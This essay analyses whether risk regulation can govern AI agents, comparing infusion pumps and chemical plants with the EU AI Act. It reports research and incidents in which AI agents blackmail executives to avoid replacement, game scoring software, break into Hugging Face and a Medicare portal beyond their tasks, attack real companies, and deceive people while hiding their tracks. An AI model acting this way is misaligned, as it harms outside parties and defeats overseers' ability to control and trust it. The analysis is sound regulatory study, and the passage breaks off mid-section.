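# Can risk regulation govern AI systems that choose their own actions?

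## What does risk regulation assume, and what is an AI agent?

Risk regulation sets legal safety duties according to how likely a product or activity is to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. Governments apply it to medical devices, machinery, aircraft, chemical plants and much else. Most of the work takes place before anyone gets hurt. The manufacturer or operator identifies what could go wrong, reduces the risk to a level the law accepts, and shows a regulator or independent assessor how it did so. In 2024 the European Union extended this approach to artificial intelligence with its AI Act, which imposes heavier duties for systems in higher risk classes.

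AI agents are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions to pursue a goal, with little human involvement. A company can give an agent a queue of customer complaints to handle, or a piece of software to write and test, and let it decide the steps. Lawyers and engineers disagree about whether risk regulation can cope with such systems, and many of the terms they use come from work on pumps, pipework and volcanoes.

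### Risk, hazard, exposure and harm

Regulators use "risk" more narrowly than ordinary speech, where it can mean a danger, a chance or a bad outcome. The AI Act, in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3*, defines risk as the probability of harm combined with "the severity of that harm". The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) illustrates the idea with volcanoes. An enormous but very unlikely eruption may carry less risk than a moderate one that is much more probable.

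A hazard is the source of possible harm, such as a volcanic eruption. Exposure is who or what the hazard could reach, such as the people and buildings on the volcano's slope. Zanotti and colleagues add vulnerability, meaning how badly the hazard would harm whatever it reached, and note that there is no risk if any of the three is missing. Regulators can therefore act on any of them. Banning asbestos removes a hazard. Closing a cracked bridge reduces exposure, though the crack remains. Shelters and evacuation plans make people less vulnerable to an eruption that nobody can prevent.

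Article 3 does not define harm, but its definition of a "serious incident" gives a fair idea of what the drafters had in mind: death or serious damage to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

### One pump, step by step

An infusion pump delivers fluid, usually a drug, into a patient at a controlled rate. That is its only function, and regulators have more than two decades of records on how it fails. In December 2014, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, issued guidance on these pumps called *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but it covers nearly all of the risk management method set out in the international standard ISO 14971. Under that standard, according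 to *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas*, manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks, control them, and check that the controls work, for as long as the product is in use.

The manufacturer starts by stating what the pump is for. FDA asks where it will be used, how the drug enters the body, which patients it will treat and whether it has any special uses. For example, a pump might be intended for trained hospital staff to deliver approved drugs intravenously to adults. The intended use determines many of the pump's requirements. A pump that patients carry around must withstand water, altitude and knocks, and a pump for home use must be usable by people with no clinical background. FDA also includes the tubing, the network, the room, the user and the patient in the system being assessed.

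FDA also tells manufacturers to consider "predictable misuse" of the pump. In its examples, a nurse bypasses the dose limits because they don't fit the treatment, or because the pump requires a bypass so often that she has stopped reading the screen. Someone muffles the loudspeaker, or a patient at home tampers with the settings to get more of the drug. Manufacturers don't intend any of this, but anyone who has watched people use machines could predict it.

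Then the manufacturer lists hazards. FDA names four for the pump as a system: delivering the right drug in the wrong amount, at the wrong time or to the wrong place; delivering the wrong drug; contamination; and physical injury such as burns, shocks or air bubbles in the blood. The manufacturer then identifies what could cause each one, such as a kinked tube, a stuck key or software that writes past the end of its memory. FDA sorts these causes into eight groups, from electrical faults to user error. It also asks for the sequence of events that leads from each cause to a dangerous situation, since a kinked tube matters much more if the alarm has failed too.

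Each of these risks needs an estimate of probability and severity. One cause on the FDA's list is a user double-striking a key, which can turn 5 millilitres an hour into 55. If, to use invented figures, this happens once in every 5,000 programmings and hospitals program this pump model a million times a year, there will be 200 wrong settings a year. The severity depends on the drug, since a strong opioid at eleven times the intended rate can kill a patient, while salt water may do little harm.

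To reduce the risk, engineers prefer to design a danger out, then to guard against it, and to rely on warnings last. Hospital pumps routinely have software limits on dose and rate, along with alarms for blocked tubes and lost power. Suppose a limit triggers an alert for 95 per cent of the double-struck keys, or 190 of the 200 wrong settings. If nurses heed every alert, only the other ten wrong settings get through. If alerts appear so often that nurses click past half of them, another 95 get through, for a total of 105. The control therefore depends on how people respond to it. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* similarly cautions that pump alarms depend on a clinician who is close enough to notice them and fix the fault.

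The risk left after all this is the residual risk. Manufacturers have to judge whether it is acceptable, and FDA wants them to justify their criteria. Ten overdoses a year might be tolerable for saline but not for an opioid.

The manufacturer then has to persuade somebody else that the pump is safe. European law calls this step conformity assessment, a check before sale or use that a product meets the legal requirements. For most pumps in the United States, the manufacturer has to show that the new pump is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on sale. FDA recommends doing this with a safety case, a structured argument that links claims about the pump to evidence. Every hazardous situation should have at least one control, with proof that the control works in the finished design. FDA also recommends a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete, which is harder to show.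 The approval covers the pump as the manufacturer submitted it, and FDA expects most later changes to need a new submission.

FDA keeps monitoring pumps after they are sold, and its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* describes adverse event reports and factory inspections as still an important way of finding problems. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Plum Solo Precision IV Pump* (2026) covers a recall that began on 29 April 2026 because, according to the manufacturer, the pump might not show an alert when a clinician exceeded a soft limit on the dose, the same control as in the invented example above. FDA attributed the fault to a software design change. A recalled device can also stay in use. AABB's *Class I Recall Issued for Fresenius Kabi Ivenix Large Volume Pump Software* (2026) concerns pumps that hospitals kept using while they updated the software, which had several faults, including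 a misleading battery reading. Manufacturing Chemist's *Fresenius Kabi issues urgent software correction for Ivenix infusion pumps* reported two serious injuries and no deaths associated with the faults as of November 2025.

### The same idea in a chemical plant

Regulators supervise a chemical plant for as long as the operator runs it, whereas a product can be assessed once, before it is sold. The hazard and operability study, a standard technique in process safety, shows that the reasoning is much the same in both cases.

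A team of engineers goes through the drawings of the plant section by section. For each section they write down the design intent, for example that a pipe carries ten cubic metres of coolant an hour from the tank to the reactor. Then they run through a fixed set of guide words (no, more, less, reverse, other than) and ask what each would mean for that section. "No flow" would mean that the reactor loses its coolant and overheats. A closed valve or a failed pump could cause this. The team then asks what would detect or stop the problem, such as a temperature alarm or an automatic shutdown. If nothing would, they need to add a safeguard.

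So in this method, a hazard is a departure from what the designer intended. Design intent plays the same role for the plant as intended purpose does for the pump. FDA includes hazard and operability studies among the methods pump manufacturers can use, and its own list of operational hazards resembles what the guide words would produce for a drip line. A blocked tube is "no flow", a pump that lets the drug run freely is "more flow", and the list also includes fluid running backwards.

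### Four assumptions

Both methods depend on assumptions about the thing being assessed. Statutes usually don't list these assumptions, and legal writers classify them differently. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, report that earlier scholarship found three in the AI Act: that the law deals with discrete technical objects, that their risks stay the same, and that the parties keep fixed roles. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, emphasize what people know and control. Regulation of both pumps and plants relies mainly on four assumptions.

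1. The purpose is stable. The pump that the assessor examines for intravenous use on a ward will still be for intravenous use on a ward next year. If the manufacturer wants to sell it for something else, that is a new decision by a person, and it sends the manufacturer back to the start.

2. The set of behaviours is bounded. A pump can deliver too much, too little, too late, the wrong thing or nothing at all. It can leak, burn somebody or fall off its stand. The list is long, but a competent team can get most of the way to the end of it.

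3. The hazard does not react to its controls. A kinked tube does not look for a way round the blockage alarm, and a runaway reaction may overwhelm a relief valve but cannot plan for it. This is what lets an engineer multiply the rate of a fault by the failure rate of its safeguard. The two can still fail together, and FDA lists common-cause failures for that reason, but the fault does not go looking for the gap.

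4. A responsible party has both knowledge and control. Somebody understands the risk well enough to foresee it, has the means to do something about it, and can explain afterwards what went wrong.

The record on pumps supports the second assumption fairly well. *A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2019) examined 70 recalls from 2001 to 2017, all in FDA's most serious class. It found that inaccurate dosing was an important source of risk and that component failure was the main direct cause, both of which a reader of the 2014 guidance would expect. The recent cases look similar. FDA's lists already included users not knowing how much battery is left and pumps being dropped. The second of these is the subject of FDA's *Infusion Pump Correction*, a later notice about the Ivenix device. Manufacturers are still surprised by some problems, but mostly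 by ones that were already on the lists. However, FDA notes that manufacturers had reported the cause of some problems as "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these to the design.

People complicate the third assumption. Nurses find ways round dose limits, patients tamper with devices, and FDA's list of considerations includes deliberate security breaches, in which intruders react to the defences. The law can accommodate this because a human does the adapting, and the manufacturer can try to anticipate human conduct. Lawmakers have had less reason to plan for a device that adapts. Reed and colleagues warn that training by reward may encourage AI agents to find ways round monitoring, though that claim needs its own evidence.

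Reed and colleagues state the fourth assumption explicitly. They argue that regulation makes firms responsible because it supposes that firms can predict the risks their activities create and can therefore put controls in place. They cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who hold that accountability makes sense only if one party has both knowledge and control at the same time. This is roughly true of a pump. The manufacturer knows the code and can update it, and the hospital knows its patients and trains its nurses. Neither knows everything, but it is usually clear whom to ask about which part.

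### The same terms in the EU AI Act

The AI Act writes much of this into law through its definitions. The five that matter most for agents are in Article 3, paraphrased below.

- Intended purpose is the use that the provider intends for the system, "including the specific context and conditions of use". The place to look for it is what the provider has written: the instructions for use, the sales and promotional material, and the technical documentation.
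- Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that departs from the intended purpose but can come about through "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour", or because the system interacts with other systems, AI systems among them.
- A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. Charging money for it makes no difference.
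- A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, unless the use is personal and non-professional.
- A substantial modification is a change after the system has gone on the market or into service, which the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose.

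These definitions fit the pump fairly easily. The manufacturer is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, a nurse skipping the dose alert is foreseeable misuse, and new software that turns a ward pump into a home pump is a substantial modification. The definition of misuse also covers interaction with other AI systems, which isn't relevant to the pump. Applying the Act to agents raises the question of how far that definition covers unexpected conduct by the system itself.

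The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation left all five definitions unchanged but rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. If anything, the law now relies more on intended purpose than before.

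The word "deployer" can confuse anyone who reads the legal literature alongside the Act. Reed and colleagues use it for the firm that adapts a developer's model to a particular job, and they call the party that then puts the model to work the "user". Under the Act, that last party is the deployer.

### What an AI agent is

The AI Act does not define an agent. Nannini and colleagues regard this as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems in general and its drafters did not want to rewrite it each time the technology changed. An agent still falls within the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers machine-based systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. Nannini and colleagues distinguish agents from other AI systems by five functions they perform.

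A customer-service agent, one of the types in their survey, shows all five. When a customer writes that a parcel never came, the agent breaks the task into ordered steps, which is planning. It uses outside software, such as the order database and the payment system, which is tool use. It goes through the intermediate steps without asking a person to approve each one. It changes something in the outside world by issuing a refund or changing an order. If the payment system rejects the refund, the agent tries again, tries something else or passes the case to a person.

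Nannini and colleagues treat tool use as the critical difference between an agent and a large language model on its own, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. A model without tools can give bad advice about refunds, but someone else has to issue them. The other functions vary in degree. Some agents need a person to confirm every action, and others run many steps without confirmation.

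The distinction between model and agent also matters in law. An agent is a system, and one company often builds it on a model that another supplies. The Act regulates the two separately, placing one set of duties on the provider of the general-purpose model and, if the use is high-risk, another set on the agent's provider and deployer.

An artificial pancreas, which connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through a control algorithm, has only some of the five functions. It doses the patient without waiting for approval, has a major effect on their health, and adjusts as new readings come in. Few people would call it an agent. It can only adjust the dose of insulin and, in some versions, of a second hormone, glucagon. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* accordingly lists too much and too little of each hormone as the main hazards of the complete system.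 A machine can therefore act alone and still have few possible actions. The range of actions becomes large when it can also plan and use tools in an open-ended way.

Reed and colleagues distinguish solution autonomy from goal autonomy, crediting the distinction to Erik Miehling and colleagues. An agent has solution autonomy if it can choose how to pursue a goal that a person has set, and goal autonomy if it can choose or change the goal itself. If a manager tells an agent to clear the backlog of complaints by Friday, the agent exercises solution autonomy when it decides which complaints to take first, which databases to search and whether to enlist a second AI system. It would exercise goal autonomy if it gave up on the complaints and pursued an end that nobody had given it.

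The distinction between choosing means and choosing ends is less clear in practice than in theory. An agent that plans will set intermediate goals, such as getting access to the payment system, and whether such a goal counts as a means or an end depends on how finely one describes the task. The distinction is still useful to regulators, because a risk assessment based on a system's purpose has a starting point as long as a person sets that purpose.

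Reed and colleagues hold that only the human user has goal autonomy. Nannini and colleagues go further in a footnote, placing systems that modify their own goals without outside control in "the domain of science fiction". Both claims are about how AI systems behave, so experiments and incidents can provide evidence for or against them. But even if both papers are right, solution autonomy would be enough to cause trouble. Reed and colleagues describe several ways an agent that keeps to its assigned goal could still do something its user neither expected nor wanted. It might recruit an untrustworthy assistant, put the user's aims above the interests of customers, or escape a constraint that kept it from reaching the goal.

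## Do AI systems really choose their own goals and actions?

Solution autonomy and goal autonomy are two ends of a range, and most surprising behavior by AI agents falls between them. Suppose again that a manager tells an agent to clear a backlog of complaints by Friday. The agent could depart from what she intended in four ways, and identifying each one requires a different kind of evidence.

An AI agent could choose an unexpected means to its goal, for instance by paying every customer ten pounds to withdraw their complaint. It is fairly easy to show that the agent chose this means itself. An investigator needs the agent's instructions, a log of its actions, and some assurance that nobody suggested the payments.

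An agent handling complaints could set a sub-goal, such as getting a supervisor's password so that it can approve larger refunds. To show this, the log has to contain steps that make sense only as ways of getting the password, and something that links the password to the complaints. A good test is to remove the reason for getting the password. If the manager raises the agent's refund limit and the agent stops looking for the password, then it was looking for the password only as a way to approve larger refunds.

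An AI system told to answer complaints could drift from that task and, three days later, be spending most of its time reorganising the customer database. Evidence of drift has to include measurements from early and late in a long stretch of work under the same instruction.

An AI system could also pursue an aim that nobody gave it, but this is much harder to establish. One strange action isn't enough evidence, because it may be a mistake or a poor way of pursuing the assigned goal. The same aim would have to appear in unrelated tasks and persist even when it doesn't help the assigned goal or harms it. People might still have caused the aim without knowing it. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which software rewards successful results, and this training can reward habits that nobody meant to encourage.

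### Science fiction, or a manner of speaking

Nannini and colleagues dismiss as science fiction a system that changes its goals with no outside intervention, control or oversight. Read strictly, this description excludes an agent that drifts from its task while its operators could still switch it off, and an agent that takes on a goal from another agent. So their claim can be true without ruling out most of the conduct that worries regulators.

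Other sceptics object to the word "goal" itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people predict a chess program's moves by treating it as if it wanted to win, which he called "the intentional stance". This works whether or not the program wants anything. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue similarly in their 2024 article *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, and that the law should therefore apply objective standards of conduct. Even METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, seems wary of such words. The Decoder reported that METR has called on companies to investigate what "motives", in quotation marks, drove their agents' misbehaviour and how training produced them.

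Risk regulation can mostly work without settling what a goal is or whether AI systems really choose their own. When an infusion pump delivers too much of a drug, engineers ask how often this happens, how bad it is and whether the dose limit stops it. People can likewise observe whether an AI agent takes harmful steps that nobody requested and whether it works around its controls.

Whether an agent has goals of its own still matters for predicting what it will do. If it breaks into a database only because its task was impossible, its operators can remove much of the danger by setting tasks it can complete. If it has a standing aim, such as avoiding replacement, the behaviour will appear across very different tasks, and perhaps less often when the agent is being tested. A regulator would want to know which is true before deciding which controls to require. This is an empirical question about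 patterns of behaviour, and answering it doesn't require a view on machine minds.

### Experiments

The pricing experiments in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, are a very clear case of AI systems using unexpected means. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer simulated a market with two competing sellers and gave each seller a pricing agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. In each of 300 rounds, an agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price. The instructions told it to maximise its own seller's long-run profit but did not mention collusion, and the agents had no channel for talking to each other.

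Prices quickly rose above the competitive level anyway. They were lower, though still above that level, when the prompt reminded the agent that undercutting a rival usually brings more sales. The researchers traced part of the effect to the agents' avoidance of price wars. Profit was the assigned goal throughout, so there is no need to suppose that the agents had aims of their own, but real customers would still have paid more.

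Unrequested action can also come from confusion. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, asked Claude to run an office vending machine at a profit. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. It offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and red tie, and when told it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. It would be odd to describe any of this as Claude choosing a goal, because it was doing its assigned job badly.

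*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, published by Rauno Arike and colleagues in 2025, is an early test of goal drift. They gave agents a goal in a simulated stock-trading task, then pressured them to pursue a competing one. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which language models process text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. As the record of the task grew longer, the agents became more likely to repeat patterns already in it, and this tendency was associated with drift. That looks more like habit than a decision to adopt a new goal, but the distinction matters little to an operator who has left the agent unsupervised for a week.

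*Agentic Misalignment*, which Aengus Lynch and colleagues published with Anthropic in June 2025, comes closer to testing whether models pursue aims that nobody gave them. The researchers placed 16 models from several developers in a fictional company, with a harmless business goal and access to email. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive is having an affair and is about to replace it with another system. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced the blackmail but did not end it.

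The models' apparent drive to survive could simply be a sub-goal rather than an instinct for self-preservation, since a model that stays in place can usually go on pursuing its assigned goal. But some models resorted to blackmail even when the replacement would have pursued the same goal, which is harder to explain this way. However, the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options, and the models may have treated the scenario as fiction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of runs where it stated that the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent where it stated that it was a test. The experiment used mid-2025 models in an invented office, so its rates are a poor guide to how often later models would resort to blackmail in a real one.

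### The incidents of 2026

Between April and July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) acted on real computer systems in ways nobody had requested. The main accounts are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is an outside investigation of the OpenAI case. Most of these events began as hacking exercises, which developers use to find out how dangerous a model could be. Typically the agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the "flag".

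| Incident | What people asked for | What the system did | What people had configured | Who suffered harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Attack a practice program through one specified weakness and return the flag | About 1,200 agents pooled their work, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data | Isolation that failed; production safeguards and reasoning monitors not in use; many impossible tasks | Hugging Face, which lost credentials and some private data; OpenAI's own research systems; users of other services |
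| Medicare statistics portal, 18 June | Research public spending on medicine | Entered the portal after it refused a request, and read non-public files | An internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models | Services Australia, which runs Medicare; no evidence of access to patient records |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Break into a fictional company and find the flag | In four runs, attacked a real company with a matching name and reached several hundred rows of its data | A prompt that ruled out internet access, on machines that had it; standard safeguards off | The real company |
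| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Find the flag in another fictional scenario | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems | The same false prompt and missing safeguards | A security company whose credentials the agent took; any other owners of those systems |
| Anthropic, internal research model | Find the flag in a third scenario | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, then stopped | The same false prompt and missing safeguards | That company |
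| AISI, 25–28 July | Solve a challenge on a simulated network | Took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, including an attempt to plant malicious code in a real project | Internet deliberately on; developers' misuse filters off; no live monitoring; some faulty prompts | AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the agent targeted real people with deceptive messages |

In the Hugging Face case, impossible tasks caused much of the trouble. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks in the exercise, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from METR and one from Redwood Research, found that agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to fool the scoring software. The agents worked out the flags within hours, but they expected the scorer to check that they had used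 the specified weakness, and they went to Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags without the attack.

Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed interest in the scorer or its code, and 89 expressed interest in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. This is a fairly pure example of a sub-goal.

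Some agents drifted further from their task. One wrote in its reasoning log that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary", and others ran experiments that would probably make them fail, because the results might help the rest. That meets part of the test for an aim that nobody gave them, since they were risking their own success. But there are more ordinary explanations. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate in other settings and thinks the habit carried over. For a quarter of the 100 agents, the apparent reasons for joining included an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and agents may have taken such requests for instructions. Some of the volunteers also already believed that they couldn't pass. There is good evidence that agents drifted from their task, but much weaker evidence that any of them had acquired a lasting aim of its own.

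Training seems to have taught the agents some of this behaviour. OpenAI's review found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced this behaviour. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more common. The first dates from 12 May, and an internal team noticed some of the activity later that month. The leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know what it meant.

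Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task, and in many logs the agents acknowledged that it was not. A few agents declined to take part, and one vetoed another's plan to email a researcher for access to data, but doubts rarely changed what the agents did. In a handful of transcripts an agent considered alerting a human, but none tried. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's review, took a milder view of the intruder. Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that it "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously as it mapped out what it could do.

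The counts of motives are rough. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on AI agents to read most of the text. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several of its errors and expect they missed others. The attacking agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts. Separately, eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) reported access to four accounts on four public services other than Hugging Face.

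The Australian case is more telling than its modest damage suggests, because nobody had set the agent a hacking exercise. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from a national health institute. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the portal denied the agent certain information, but the agent got in anyway. It read parts of the program's files and settings, left a small test file on the server and read the file back.

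OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also wanted to know why government systems had failed to notice. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer called the breaches accidental and "not super sophisticated", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, including non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the company had also informed more than 100 organisations worldwide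 of incidents with misaligned agents.

Anthropic's three cases come from six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. It attributes them mainly to false belief. The prompt told the models that everything was a simulation, so they treated real companies as simulated. At one point, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real. It then concluded again that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

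The Opus 4.7 runs fit this explanation less well. In all four, the model eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic says the models that continued did so because they assumed the real system was part of the challenge, but its detailed account describes such reasoning in only two of the four runs.

At AISI, Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of them were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into an open-source project. The agent invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI regards the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls such conduct "genie behavior" in *More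 Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). AISI cannot yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

The list is almost certainly incomplete. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters broke the story. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

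### Misuse, defect and system-initiated harm

These cases can be sorted by who or what chose the harmful course of action. In misuse, a person chose it. The employees who talked the vending agent into steep discounts are a mild example. None of the incidents in the table are misuse, since nobody told an agent to target Hugging Face or Medicare.

A defect is a failure of the system to do its job, and the harm it causes is not the result of a plan. Claude's sale of metal cubes below cost was a defect, as is a stuck key on a pump. System-initiated harm results from a course of action that the system chose and that no person instructed or intended. The attack on Hugging Face is the clearest example.

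The last two might well have the same name in product law, but the difference is worth keeping for safety engineering. A kinked tube stays where it is when the alarm sounds, whereas the agent in the Australian case was refused at one institution and went to another. On liability, Keith (2026) reported in *Panel* that experts at a Washington discussion thought it harder to establish where no person had intended the harm.

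The boundaries also depend on what people know. A seller who installed pricing agents in 2023 might not have expected them to keep prices high. But if a seller has read Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer and installs the agents to keep prices high, he has made that choice himself, and the harm to customers is closer to misuse.

One could argue, with good reason, that there is no such thing as system-initiated harm, because human mistakes contributed to several of these incidents. People set impossible tasks, left safeguards off and gave false briefings, and the software responded as such software does. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models compromise infrastructure when free to choose. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its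 current monitoring, had it been running, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both are the company's own findings, made with hindsight, but they suggest that people had more control than they used.

The objection is largely right about Anthropic's cases. The company regards them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the fit between a model's conduct and its developers' intentions. A demolition crew with the wrong address has not chosen to destroy the wrong house. But in the Opus 4.7 runs, the model acted more like a crew that saw somebody lived there and kept going.

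In some of AISI's runs, faulty prompts led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But AISI found similar conduct in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, and concluded that the faults did not fully explain it. At OpenAI, the instructions limited each agent to one weakness in one program. A few agents refused to join, even though they encountered the same message board under the same weak safeguards as the others. The missing safeguards explain how the harm reached outsiders, but not why the agents went after Hugging Face. An investigator would have to record both the agents' plan and the human omission, and finding one does not rule out the other.

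The objection is weakest in the case of the Medicare breach. The task was ordinary research, the accounts from OpenAI and Australian ministers mention no false briefing, and the portal had refused the request. However, the agent did lack the usual safeguards, and OpenAI may yet disclose a flaw in its instructions. Only the full record of the run could show whether the agent had drifted from its research or had merely chosen a bad way to finish it.

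## Can risk be estimated when the system chooses what it does?

Engineers have long records of stuck keys and kinked tubes, so they can estimate how often a drug pump will deliver the wrong dose. But an AI agent can cause harm even when every part works, because it picked a bad way to finish a task. In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) argues that ordinary risk assessment is inadequate for this kind of harm. Faroldi directs a research centre on reasoning and AI at the University of Pavia and sat on the working group for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models.

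In his account, risk assessment presupposes a defined and stable purpose that limits what the system might do, a bounded set of foreseeable misuses, and probabilities and severities of harm that an assessor can work out. He thinks AI agents violate all three assumptions, and that better data and more careful testing will not help because the problem is inherent in general agents.

### Purpose, misuse and probability

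People buy a general assistant to do whatever they need, so its provider seems unable to state a purpose that is both accurate and useful for assessing risk. An assessor learns nothing about what could go wrong from "helping users", and any narrower purpose would misdescribe the product. This argument is less convincing for an agent sold only to handle complaints, because the company can truthfully state that purpose.

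But even when an agent's purpose is narrow, an assessor can infer less from it than from a pump's. A pump can only move fluid, so its purpose largely determines how it will do its job. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had a clear purpose, to research public spending on medicine. That purpose determined what would count as success, but not how the agent would achieve it. Product law can handle kitchen knives and laptops, which have no narrow purpose, but a person chooses each use of a knife.

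On misuse, Faroldi compares a coffee machine, which people can misuse in a few ways, with a coding agent, which can do almost anything a computer can. Agents chain actions together in sequences that no developer anticipated, and they can discover new ones themselves. Much of this is system-initiated harm, since no person is misusing anything. He cites the blackmail experiments of Lynch and colleagues as confirming that agents produce harmful sequences absent from their training data. That seems to read too much into the experiments, because blackmail is common in fiction and language models train on so much text that they have probably seen examples of it.

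The number of possible sequences also matters less than he suggests. A pump can deliver a wrong dose in infinitely many ways, if one counts every fraction of a millilitre, but the FDA puts them all under one heading. Assessors can group an agent's actions by outcome too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on a model it released in September, sorts bad outcomes in office work into seven categories, including unauthorised transactions, leaked data and weakened security. Such lists keep growing, though. OpenAI now tracks 11 categories of misaligned behaviour in coding work, up from six.

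Faroldi's case is most persuasive on probability. An agent can change the odds of harm by learning, by acting strategically, or by altering its surroundings, for example by sending an email or starting a transaction. How bad the harm gets then depends partly on what the agent does next. Regulators have some experience of this because people behave this way too. Burglars who find the door locked try the window, so nobody claims to know the burglary rate for a new type of lock from factory tests.

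Faroldi calls all these failures "conceptual", but his own brief gives a reason to doubt that. It defines two measures of risk for agents in closed settings. If the concept of risk works inside a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) but not outside it, the difference is how much the assessor knows about the agent and its surroundings, which is a matter of degree.

Computer scientists have known since the 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will ever do some given thing. This limit applies to pump software as well as AI, so it doesn't establish that risk estimation fails in principle for AI in particular. Engineers can approve a pump because they only have to check one program, which somebody wrote to be checkable. A language model's inner workings are produced by training, which makes them harder to check. This difficulty is practical, but it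 may be severe enough to leave a regulator roughly where Faroldi says.

### Risk as a sum over courses of action

For each course of action that an agent might take, multiply the probability that it takes it by the severity of the resulting harm, then add up the results:

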